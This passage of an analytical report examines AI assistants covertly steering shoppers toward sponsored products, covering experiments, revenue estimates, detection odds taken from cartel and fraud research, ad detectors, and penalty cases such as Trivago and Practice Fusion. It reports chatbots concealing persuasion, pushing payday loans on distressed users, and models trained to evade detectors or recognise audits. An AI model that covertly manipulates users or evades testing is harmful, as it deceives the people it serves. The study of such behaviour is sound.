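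Salvi and colleagues interpret the equal rates as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. But most people in every version preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so they may not have cared much which book they got. If so, the experiment shows how easily a chatbot can sway people who are nearly indifferent, and is weaker evidence about people with firm preferences.

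### How hard to steer

A company that steers users has to decide how strongly to do it. Unlabelled persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search engine, and concealed persuasion raised it by 18.3. The concealing models used milder tactics, writing only 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others and dismissing the alternatives in a sentence much less often. Concealment reduced the extra sponsored choices by 53 per cent and the detection score by 47 per cent.

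For a company that weighs its gain against its expected penalty, concealment is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of sanction by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain. Otherwise, whenever concealed steering is profitable, steering harder is more profitable. On these figures, the chance of sanction would have to fall by more than 53 per cent. Users' detection fell by slightly less than that, but much has to happen before a user's suspicion leads to a sanction. An authority that acts only once complaints reach a certain level might never investigate the subtler version. However, an instruction to hide the persuasion would be damaging evidence if an investigator found it.

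The labelled version outsold the concealed one by 14.8 points, so a company that cared only about sales in a single session would do better to warn users and persuade them openly than to steer them covertly. A company would gain from secrecy only if the warning and labels eventually drove users away or made them trust the assistant less, which can't be determined from one session.

### Would the effect survive real shopping?

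The ebook experiment's results could be too high or too low because it differs from real shopping. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. People buying a laptop would probably check more carefully. Over many sessions, users might come to trust the assistant more or grow suspicious of it. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote the products each user was most likely to accept.

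Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) found similar results in an earlier, simpler experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants discussed two products with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant had instructions to favour one product without lying. About 36 per cent of participants would have chosen differently had it favoured the other one. Because that figure compares steering in opposite directions, the effect compared with no steering would be about half as large if both directions worked equally well. Sixty-one per cent of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the ebook shop, perhaps because there were only two products to compare. The effect remained significant among those who noticed.

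Higher stakes don't seem to remove the effect either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, with payments that depended on their choices. The funds tracked the same index but charged different fees, and for any given investment one was worse whatever the market did. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points, compared with no advice. It was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human amateurs working for a commission also steered people toward the worse fund, but less effectively. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 participants, chatbots with hidden incentives moved people toward harmful options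 in financial and emotional decisions.

Users may be able to defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study by Wu and colleagues of how readily models follow a sponsorship instruction. The tests involved no human participants and used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The system prompt said that a travel site had a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The model had to advise a user on two flights to Mumbai with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. These rates depend on which model grades the answers. With a different grading model, the rate for the same open-weight replies was 71 per cent.

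The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models, and this result hardly depended on the grader. The table may not be the main reason, despite the paper's title. A request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, reduced the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 per cent. This rule works for flights, where price largely decides the choice, but few people choose a novel or a surgeon that way. The model was also given both flights. If a company removed the cheaper flight before the list reached the model, the table would not include it.

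Users make protective requests only if they suspect something, and the ebook experiment suggests that most don't. Maier and colleagues also point to an exception for harmful products. When the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress, the open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that people in distress are in no position to shop around, so neither better prompts nor price-comparison sites would help them much. However, the researchers tested protective requests only on flights.

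### An estimate of the gain

The results from the ebook shop allow a rough estimate. Suppose users make 100 million purchases through an assistant, spend $40 on each, and buy from sponsored sellers as often as the participants did. Sponsored sellers pay the company 10 per cent of each sale, and the others pay nothing. The number of purchases, the price and the fee are invented.

| How the assistant treats sponsored sellers | Fee income | Extra income compared with search placement |
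|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored products first | $90 million | – |
| Chatbot, sponsored products first | $107 million | $18 million |
| Concealed persuasion | $163 million | $73 million |
| Labelled persuasion | $222 million | $132 million |
| Unlabelled persuasion | $245 million | $155 million |

Concealed persuasion increases the sponsored sellers' share by 18.3 points, which is 18.3 million purchases. The company earns $4 on each, for an extra $73 million, or 73 cents for every purchase on the platform. Nearly all of this would be profit, since the company has to answer the user's question either way.

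The $73 million estimate depends heavily on what the company would have done instead. Concealed persuasion gains about $83 million compared with an honest chatbot that ignored sponsorship, which would presumably send about 20 per cent of buyers to the sponsored fifth of sellers. The gain is about $55 million compared with a chatbot that only lists sponsored sellers first. Concealed persuasion earns about $59 million less than labelled persuasion, at least until users react to the labels. If people spending their own money are only a quarter as easy to persuade as the ebook readers, the $73 million falls to $18 million.

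A company that steers through a system prompt may be able to gain more by negotiating a higher commission without making the steering more obvious, because the assistant could go on recommending much the same products. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo what commission the travel site earned, and raising it from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80 points. A model trained to maximise revenue might respond more strongly to the commission.

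For comparison, advertising in ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Annualised revenue is recent sales expressed as a yearly rate, so OpenAI had not yet earned that sum. The number of advertisers has since grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the higher figure may not last.

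The estimated $73 million is about 4 per cent of the pre-holiday rate. But it is based on 100 million purchases a year, only one for every ten of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. At 73 cents per purchase, a gain of $1 billion would take about 1.4 billion purchases, or between one and two a year per user. Hidden steering could therefore bring in as much as a large advertising business, but only once buying through an assistant became routine.

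The temptation to steer also depends on how badly a company needs the money. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the previous quarter. An extra billion dollars a year would therefore be welcome, though far too little to cover losses of that size. These figures are not evidence that OpenAI steers its users.

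### What users lose

The company's gain is a poor measure of users' losses. In the estimate, concealed persuasion redirects 18.3 million purchases and earns the company $4 on each, or about $73 million in total. Users would lose about $18 million if the average loss per redirected purchase were $1, and $183 million if it were $10.

Users probably lost little in the ebook experiment, because the books came from readers' lists of the best titles of two decades, and people who had been steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The loss was large in the flight test. A user who follows the sponsored recommendation pays $1,350 instead of $600 for a comparable flight, taking the middle of each price range, and so loses $750. At a 10 per cent commission the company receives $135, and the airline gets most of the rest. If the cheaper airline would also have paid 10 per cent, the company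 gains only $75 by steering, a tenth of the user's loss.

In an experiment reported in ProMarket, people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more, even when they did not get better products. This alone doesn't prove steering, because some of the extra spending might also occur with an honest assistant. Only the part that hidden steering adds counts as harm here.

A theoretical model helps to explain which products a company would push. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal as *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), describes a platform that offers a customer one product at a time. Each product is either good or worthless, and the customer finds out only by using it. A good product never disappoints, but a worthless one eventually does, and the customer then stops paying for it.

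Some worthless products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or delayed costs hide their faults for a time. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. Bad news then arrives at a rate γ, which adds an average wait of 1/γ. If faults take a month to show once the gloss has worn off, the customer finds out after about five weeks when the gloss lasts a week, and after 25 months when it lasts two years.

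The platform charges the most the customer will pay, which in the model equals the customer's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Each month without bad news raises both the estimate and the price. A platform with no special information offers whatever the customer thinks is best and replaces it when it disappoints. But a platform with data on similar customers can tell which products are glossy and therefore worthless, and the customer does not realise that it can.

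How the platform uses this knowledge depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a glossy product will soon disappoint and stop earning money, so the platform avoids it. Both the platform and the customer are then better off than without the data. If the gloss lasts, the platform can sell the worthless product at a rising price for a long time, and may prefer it even to a product that the customer rates more highly. The platform's profit then rises, but the customer loses more than the platform gains. A larger range of products can make this loss worse, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

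The result depends on customers being naive. If they understood what the platform knew, they could treat any offer other than the product they thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform's data would then be useless to it. The experiments suggest that naivety is a reasonable assumption for now, since most ebook readers noticed nothing and even a disclosed interest did not make the bank's chatbot less effective. The model also leaves out competition, which might restrain a platform whose customers could easily switch. The platform in the model sets prices, whereas an AI assistant usually earns a commission. A one-off commission should strengthen the temptation to manipulate, because the company keeps it even if the product later disappoints.

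The model suggests that an AI company's self-interest gives users some protection when they buy headphones, which they can judge within days, but little when they buy insurance, food supplements or investments. Greubel and colleagues point out that a small difference in annual fees compounds over decades. Suppose an assistant steers a $10,000 investment into a fund that returns 5.5 per cent a year after fees, when an otherwise identical fund returns 6 per cent. After 30 years the investor has about $49,800 instead of $57,400. The $7,600 difference is worth about $1,300 at the time of the investment, discounted at 6 per cent a year. If the fund pays the AI company a single referral fee of $100, the investor loses about thirteen times what the company gains, and may never find out.

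## How likely is hidden steering to be caught?

For a gain of $1 billion, the break-even penalty is $2 billion if authorities punish half of offenders and $20 billion if they punish one in twenty. Nobody has measured how likely hidden steering is to be punished, since no authority has publicly found a case at a large AI company. Researchers who study accounting fraud and price-fixing have a similar problem, because their records contain only offenders that were caught. But they have found ways to estimate how many escape, and those estimates are the best available starting point for AI.

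### Frauds that surfaced when an auditor collapsed

In 2001, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large public companies in the United States. Late that year, an accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and Andersen soon collapsed. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the accounts they took over closely. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals at other companies.

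Three economists used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that surfaced among them was fraud that ordinary scrutiny would have missed. Suppose fraud comes to light at 1 per cent of ordinary companies and 3 per cent of former Andersen clients. If the closer scrutiny found everything, then 3 per cent of companies were committing fraud and ordinary scrutiny catches a third of them. If it missed some, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third, so the method gives an upper limit on the share caught. The economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, because the sudden scrutiny could not have deterred those.

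Their best estimate was that 33 per cent of frauds come to light, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The estimate depended on the definition of fraud. It was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed and 52 per cent for accounting cases in which the US financial regulator took action. Nearly all of these frauds are alleged, because companies settle such cases before a verdict.

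The economists found no sign that Andersen had attracted dishonest clients. They compared the companies' accounts from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients scored slightly better than the rest on the standard statistical warning scores for manipulated accounts.

A one-third chance of detection is probably too optimistic for hidden steering. A public company has to publish accounts, an auditor has to approve them, and short-sellers can make a lot of money by finding a lie in them. Nobody has to approve an assistant's recommendations, and apart from rival sellers, few people would profit from exposing a bias.

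### What the lifespan of cartels reveals

Cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree on prices, resemble hidden steering more closely, because the victims are customers who overpay without knowing it. Bryant and Eckard (1991) introduced the usual method of estimating how often authorities catch cartels. It calculates the yearly rate at which cartels end as one divided by their average duration. If cartels last five years on average, about one in five ends each year. The method assumes that this rate is constant, so a cartel in its tenth year is as likely to end as a new one.

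Bryant and Eckard applied this to 184 price-fixing cases that ended in convictions in the United States between 1961 and 1988, and estimated the chance of being caught at 13 to 17 per cent a year. Combe and colleagues (2008) used 86 convictions by the European Commission and got about 13 per cent. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) lists a lower figure for Spain, 10.7 per cent, and calculates 18 to 31 per cent for Peru.

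Harrington and Wei argue in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration* that many researchers have misread these numbers. A cartel can end because an authority discovers it or because its members fall out, and the average duration doesn't show which happened. The 15 per cent that researchers often quote is therefore the chance that a cartel ends for either reason in a given year. The chance of being caught could be anywhere between almost zero and 15 per cent. About two thirds of all cartels would end undiscovered if authorities caught 5 per cent a year, but only about one in fifteen would if they caught 14 per cent. The data on duration fit both cases equally well. Harrington admits that he misread the numbers in the same way in earlier work.

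Harrington and Wei also examined whether the cartels that authorities discover are typical. Careless cartels are more likely to be discovered and tend to end early, which makes the average duration in the sample too short. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, which makes the average too long. In data on 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the average duration was probably within 10 per cent of the true one. After allowing for this bias, Harrington and Wei put the chance that a cartel ends at 17 per cent a year. Sample bias is a minor problem compared with treating the chance that a cartel ends as the chance that it is caught, which could make the estimates several times too high.

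That confusion matters for AI because hidden steering may be more stable than a cartel. Cartel members are tempted to undercut each other, and when one does, the agreement can collapse. A company that steers users toward its own products has no partner who could undercut it.

### Catching the same company twice

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, borrowed a method from ecology that doesn't rely on duration. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many they catch again. If a lake contains 100 marked fish and the next catch includes ten of them, each fish had about a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

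A company that is never caught again may have escaped notice or stopped fixing prices, just as a marked fish that never reappears may have avoided the net or died. The order of the catches helps to separate these possibilities. If the European Commission caught a company in one year, not in the next, and again in the third, the company must still have been catchable in the second year, so that year counts as a miss. Ormosi estimated the chances of being caught and of continuing to fix prices that best fit the records of 492 companies that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, 94 of them more than once.

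The estimated yearly chance of being caught was below 20 per cent in all but three years, and often below 10 per cent. Ormosi summarises this as authorities discovering under a fifth of all cartels, but the estimate is a yearly chance for companies that the Commission caught at least once. Companies that it never caught are presumably harder to catch, so the estimate is also an upper limit.

In Ormosi's results, only 29 per cent of companies were still catchable a year after being caught, compared with 88 per cent in other years. Most of them may have given up price-fixing, which would suggest that sanctions deter it, or they may have learned to hide it better. The data would look the same in either case.

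### Yearly and lifetime chances

An offender with a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year has a 56 per cent chance of being caught within five years. The chance of escaping all five years is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44 per cent.

| Yearly chance of getting caught | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |

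The estimate for accounting fraud is the share of all frauds that are caught, so it isn't directly comparable with the yearly figures for cartels. A one-third chance of being caught overall corresponds to about 18 per cent a year if frauds last two years, and about 8 per cent if they last five.

Mixing yearly and multi-year figures can make a penalty several times too large or too small. Suppose steering earns a company $1 billion a year until an authority stops it, and the company has a 15 per cent chance each year of paying a fixed penalty. The break-even penalty is then $1 billion divided by 0.15, or $6.7 billion, however long the steering goes on. Dividing one year's gain by the five-year chance of 56 per cent would give only $1.8 billion, while dividing five years' gain by the yearly chance would give $33 billion.

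Peru's competition authority has to assume a chance of detection when it sets cartel fines, because it divides the illegal profit by that chance. Under rules from 2021, the chance is normally between 26 and 54 per cent. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of how the government chose this range, and their own midpoint estimate is 25 per cent a year. If they are right, a fine that assumes 54 per cent is less than half of what it should be, at least when it is based on one year's profit.

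### What is different about AI

There is no data yet on how far these estimates apply to AI, so we can only reason about it. Harrington and Wei note that industrial customers are more likely to detect a cartel than ordinary consumers are. A factory buyer who orders steel every month knows what it should cost. Someone who asks an AI assistant to recommend a hotel in Lisbon sees one answer and, as the ebook experiment suggests, usually suspects nothing.

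Even a suspicious user can't prove much, because assistants vary their answers. The same question can get different hotel recommendations on different days or for different people, and any of them may be reasonable. Steering shows up only as a difference in rates over many conversations. Suppose an honest assistant would name a certain hotel chain in 20 per cent of its answers, and steering raises this to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 80 answers from the steered assistant and 80 from an honest one. If steering raises the rate only to 25 per cent, the tester needs about 1,100 of each.

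Personalisation makes hidden steering much harder to detect. If the company steers only the 5 per cent of users who seem wealthiest, and raises the rate for them from 20 to 40 per cent, the average over all users rises by just one percentage point. A tester who doesn't know whom the company is targeting needs about 25,600 answers of each kind. Testers who use new accounts may not see the steering at all, because those accounts have no history of expensive purchases.

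Companies also change their models and system prompts often, sometimes without announcing it. A tester who collects answers over several months may be comparing two different versions. By the time an authority opens a case, the version that steered users may no longer be available to the public. Testers have no honest version to compare with and usually don't know which sellers pay. They can instead look for sellers whose share of recommendations jumps without any change in their prices or reviews. But a tester who checks 200 sellers, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, can expect about ten false alarms even if the assistant is honest.

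In other ways, hidden steering is easier to investigate than a cartel, because investigators can ask an AI system the same question tens of thousands of times. At one cent per answer, the test that needs 25,600 answers of each kind would cost about $500, which a consumer organisation or a rival could afford every month. This advantage disappears if the company can recognise automated tests and answer them honestly, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them.

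AI companies also store conversations, system prompts and training records, which may survive for years. An authority with the power to demand these records could use them to reconstruct what the assistant did, whereas members of a cartel can agree on a price in person without leaving a record. Many employees may also know about the steering. Harrington and Wei point out that a cartel with more members is more likely to be exposed because more people might reveal it, deliberately or by accident. If 100 employees know and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if only five know.

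Outside testing therefore works best against crude steering that affects everyone. A company that steers gently, or targets only some of its users, is more likely to be exposed by its own records or staff than by outside tests.

### Can software recognise a covert advertisement?

A tester with thousands of answers needs software to check them. In 2025, Touché, a yearly series of research competitions, added a task in which teams submitted programs to detect advertisements in AI answers. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers collected real answers from four AI search services, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and had language models insert advertisements into some of them. The test set had 6,748 answers, of which 2,055 contained an advertisement.

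Recall is the share of advertisements that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both are high. The last column in the table below shows what the precision would be if only one answer in a hundred contained an advertisement and the detector's error rates stayed the same.

| Detector, by team | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision if 1% of answers had an ad |
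|---|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP (first place) | 79% | 76% | 0.77 | 8% |
| Git Gud (second place) | 98% | 47% | 0.64 | 57% |
| Pirate Passau (its best entry) | 40% | 92% | 0.56 | 1.5% |

The winning detector missed a quarter of the advertisements, and a fifth of its alarms were false. If advertisements were rare, as they might be in real conversations, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The second-place detector missed half of the advertisements, but it would be more useful to an investigator because it raised fewer false alarms.

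Detectors can also score much higher when their developers do the testing. *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's paper, reports F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for the team's detectors. In the official results, the team's three entries scored 0.77, 0.51 and 0.47. The detector that scored 0.47 apparently flagged nearly every answer, so it found all the advertisements but was wrong 70 per cent of the time.

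Some teams also competed at writing advertisements that were hard to detect, so each detector could be tested on other teams' work. One of Git Gud's detectors found 63 per cent of its own team's advertisements but only 19 per cent of other teams'. TeamCMU's detector caught 66 per cent of other teams' advertisements but only 23 per cent of its own team's, because the team had trained its writing model to evade that detector. An AI company could train its model to evade any detector it can obtain.

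Better detectors are possible. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven detectors on existing examples, then had newer language models rewrite the advertisements in different styles. The hardest style to detect was a subtle mention backed by factual reasons. The share of advertisements that one detector caught fell from 93 to 59 per cent on this style, but the best detector, which labels individual words instead of judging pairs of sentences, still caught 99 per cent. A simple detector of the kind that could easily run on a phone fell from 91 to 43 per cent.

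Even the 99 per cent is a laboratory result. The researchers inserted text about a product into a finished answer, and trained the detector on many answers made the same way. Heineking and colleagues know of no public collection of real advertisements written by chatbots. The competition's 2026 edition, described in Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, also asks teams to locate and remove the advertisements, but these are still inserted text.

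A company can steer users by leaving out a cheaper rival or describing it blandly. In the ebook experiment, playing down the alternatives had the strongest link to success. A program that looks for promotional text would find none in such an answer. The organisers' detector also tended to miss advertisements for something the user had already asked about, such as a PlayStation 4 console in reply to a question about playing games on one. Paid recommendations would often be like this, since the user has asked what to buy.

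More fundamentally, a paid recommendation and a sincere one can use exactly the same words, so a detector can't show that anybody paid. It recognises the style of advertising, and the organisers' version raised false alarms over bold type and the word "consider". Investigators can still use a detector to choose which answers to examine.

### From suspicion to punishment

For a company, the relevant chance is that of actually paying a penalty. Somebody must form a credible suspicion, an authority must investigate and prove the violation, and the penalty must survive negotiations and appeals. The overall chance is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The table applies this to a five-year scheme, with an assumed chance of credible suspicion of 5 per cent a year in the low case and 20 per cent in the high case. All the figures are guesses, chosen to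 show how wide the plausible range is.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody forms a credible suspicion within five years | 23% | 67% |
| An authority investigates | 30% | 70% |
| It proves the violation | 40% | 75% |
| The company pays a substantial penalty | 60% | 90% |
| **Overall chance of sanction** | **1.6%** | **32%** |
| **Break-even penalty for a total gain of $1 billion** | **$61 billion** | **$3.1 billion** |

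None of the low figures is extreme for its step, but together they give the company only about a one in sixty chance of having to pay. The high case is close to the one-third estimate for accounting fraud. The earlier worked example assumed 20 per cent, toward the optimistic end of this range.

The chances multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, and an authority could concentrate on whichever is cheapest to raise. The steps also affect each other. An employee who hands over a system prompt instructing the model to favour a partner gives the authority both a reason for suspicion and most of the proof. A statistical test can only raise suspicion, and the company can answer that its model simply tends to recommend well-known brands.

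The overall chance of being caught therefore depends a lot on how the steering works. A written instruction is a document that several people have read, and an investigator can measure its effect, so that case probably belongs nearer the high column. If a model picked up favouritism from a training score based on sales, there may be no instruction and no employee who knows about it, so the low column seems more realistic. The break-even penalty in that column is $61 billion, which is about three years of the invented company's $20 billion annual sales and far more than it could pay.

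## What happened to companies whose software secretly favoured their own interests?

Before AI assistants became common, authorities caught several companies whose software looked neutral but served the company's interests. Court and agency documents in four such cases record what the company did and what it paid, and in three of them at least part of what it gained. Applying the break-even rule in reverse, dividing the gain by the payment gives the chance of sanction at which the violation would have stopped being profitable. For example, a company that paid ten times its gain had a financial reason to obey the law if it expected at least a one-in-ten chance of paying.

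### Trivago

Trivago's Australian hotel price comparison site highlighted one offer for each hotel in large green type, and 93 per cent of users' clicks through to booking sites went to these offers. An algorithm chose them, and a very significant factor was how much the booking site would pay Trivago for each click. In 66.8 per cent of listings, the highlighted offer was not the cheapest. Booking sites that paid less than a set minimum did not appear. These findings come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the judgment that set the penalty.

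Trivago told television viewers that its site made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". The site showed a price in green next to another in red, as if to compare them, although the red price was sometimes for a different category of room. A court found that the advertisements and the price display led users to believe the site's comparison was impartial.

Trivago's misleading claims first appeared in late 2013, according to InDaily Queensland's *Trivago cops $44 million fine over misleading hotel prices* (2022). The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, was looking into the site by September 2017, the date of a letter from Trivago's lawyers mentioned in an earlier Federal Court of Australia judgment. The regulator sued in August 2018, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.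 The violations in the judgment run from December 2016 to September 2019, so Trivago kept misleading users for a year after the lawsuit began, though by then it had made the site less misleading. It learned the size of its penalty in April 2022, more than eight years after the claims first appeared.

Trivago's gain is unusually well documented because the company kept records of the offers it had passed over. Users clicked about 54 million times on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest. If they had clicked on the cheapest offers, Trivago would have earned A$53 million to A$58 million less. Trivago argued that the court should look at profit, which was 3.25 per cent of its Australian revenue. On that basis it had gained A$1.7 million, or A$3.0 million if the margin applied to all the revenue from those clicks. The court treated both measures as relevant, and refused to disregard the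 revenue because Trivago had spent about three quarters of its income on advertising that brought in more users.

Trivago probably gained between A$6.7 million and A$53 million by ranking offers dishonestly. If it had ranked them honestly and advertised just as much, its profit would have fallen by A$53 million. But its Australian business earned only A$6.7 million in total from 2017 to 2019, so an honest Trivago would presumably have advertised less to avoid a heavy loss.

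Users overpaid by an estimated A$37 million, or about A$30 million excluding cancelled bookings. On average, about 3 per cent of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for the misleading offers, users made about 1.6 million bookings and overpaid by an average of A$23 on each, which few of them would have noticed. The estimate excludes any cheaper rooms on booking sites that had paid too little to appear.

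The court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million, which the court thought other companies would see as "an acceptable cost of doing business". But if Trivago gained A$53 million, it would have profited even if it had been certain to pay the A$44.7 million penalty. If it gained A$1.7 million to A$3.0 million, a 4 to 7 per cent chance of sanction would have been enough to offset the gain. The court's list of nine factors included the company's size and whether it acted deliberately, but not the chance of being caught.

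Raising the maximum penalty had little effect in this case. In September 2018 the maximum rose from A$1.1 million to effectively A$10 million per violation, but the penalty was about 95 per cent of the extra revenue for the first 17 months of the conduct and only about 60 per cent for the last seven. The court considered the early conduct worse, and with millions of violations, even the old maximum allowed a far larger penalty than anyone proposed.

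### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave American doctors free software for patient records. It earned money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. These were messages telling doctors what to consider for the patient they were seeing. In July 2016 it switched on a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for. The alert prompted doctors to record a pain score, question patients with repeated high scores in more detail, and then choose a treatment from a menu. The menu listed opioids, including long-acting ones, on an equal footing with physiotherapy and milder painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Federal guidelines from March 2016, which staff at both companies had read, recommended trying other treatments first and short-acting opioids before long-acting ones.

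Practice Fusion admitted all this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which does not name the drug company. Brouwer (2020), a reporter for the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, identified the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue's marketing staff had suggested changes to the draft alert that they thought would increase prescriptions.

The alert looked like ordinary clinical guidance and named no brand. Nothing in the admitted facts indicates that doctors knew who had paid for it. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the sponsor's products, although both sides expected it to encourage their use.

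Federal prosecutors in Vermont uncovered Practice Fusion's scheme with little help from the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company repeatedly told them that it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 the prosecutors told the company in writing that it was not cooperating, and they soon moved part of the investigation undercover. The company started to cooperate only after they announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. It withdrew the alert that spring, after the alert had appeared about 230 million times over nearly three years.

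Much of the evidence was in emails, including one in which an employee told colleagues to leave the sales forecast out of the written proposal and go through it with the client in person.

Practice Fusion received $959,700 for the pain alert. Nobody has estimated what patients lost. Doctors who received the alert prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This comparison doesn't show how much the alert contributed, because a doctor with many patients in pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. In the company's data, only 39 per cent of patients on long-acting opioids reported less pain, the worst result of any treatment it compared, though those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with.

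The company agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020, three and a half years after the alert went live. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, $118.6 million of this settled civil claims, which covered the pain alert, thirteen other sponsored alerts and an allegation that the company had cheated to get its software certified. The criminal part concerned only the pain alert, so it is the better figure to compare with the $959,700 gain. It consisted of a $25.4 million fine and the surrender of the $959,700, which together came to about 27 times the gain. A 3.6 per cent chance of sanction would therefore have been enough to make the deal unprofitable. The true threshold is a little lower, because building the alert cost money.

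The result is less reassuring once the drugmaker's gain is included. Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring its client $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid sales. If those sales are treated as the joint gain, Practice Fusion's criminal penalty would have offset it only if the chance of sanction was at least 32 to 43 per cent, leaving aside anything the drugmaker itself paid. The true threshold is lower because sales are not profit. Still, a sponsor that expects to earn about ten times what it pays a platform can afford to offer more if the platform hesitates over the risk.

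The penalty also fell at least partly on the wrong people. Allscripts, a health technology company, bought Practice Fusion in 2018 and said the conduct came before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. The new owner therefore bore the penalty, while the employee who had closed the deal that led to it had earned a commission.

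### Google Shopping

In January 2008, Google began to show its own price-comparison service at or near the top of its search results in Germany and the United Kingdom, and by 2013 it did so in 13 European countries. Google also used ranking algorithms that demoted rival comparison services, but did not apply them to its own service. Even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017).

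The Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, treated this as abuse of a dominant position, not deception, so its case did not depend on what Google had told users, and the announcement of the fine doesn't cover that. Users could see which service came first but could hardly have known that different rules applied to the others. The first page of results received about 95 per cent of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top result on the second page about 1 per cent.

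Competitors could notice the practice more easily than users could, because they lost visitors. The Commission found sudden drops in traffic of 85 per cent at a British site and up to 92 per cent at a German one. It opened its investigation in 2010, only about two years after the practice began, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Google fined a record €2.4bn by European Commission* (2017). But it took another seven years to reach a decision, for which it analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, according to SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024).

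Google's gain from favouring its own comparison shopping service is unknown. Traffic to the service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany, but the European Commission announced no figure for the profit and didn't estimate users' financial losses. It based the fine on the service's revenue.

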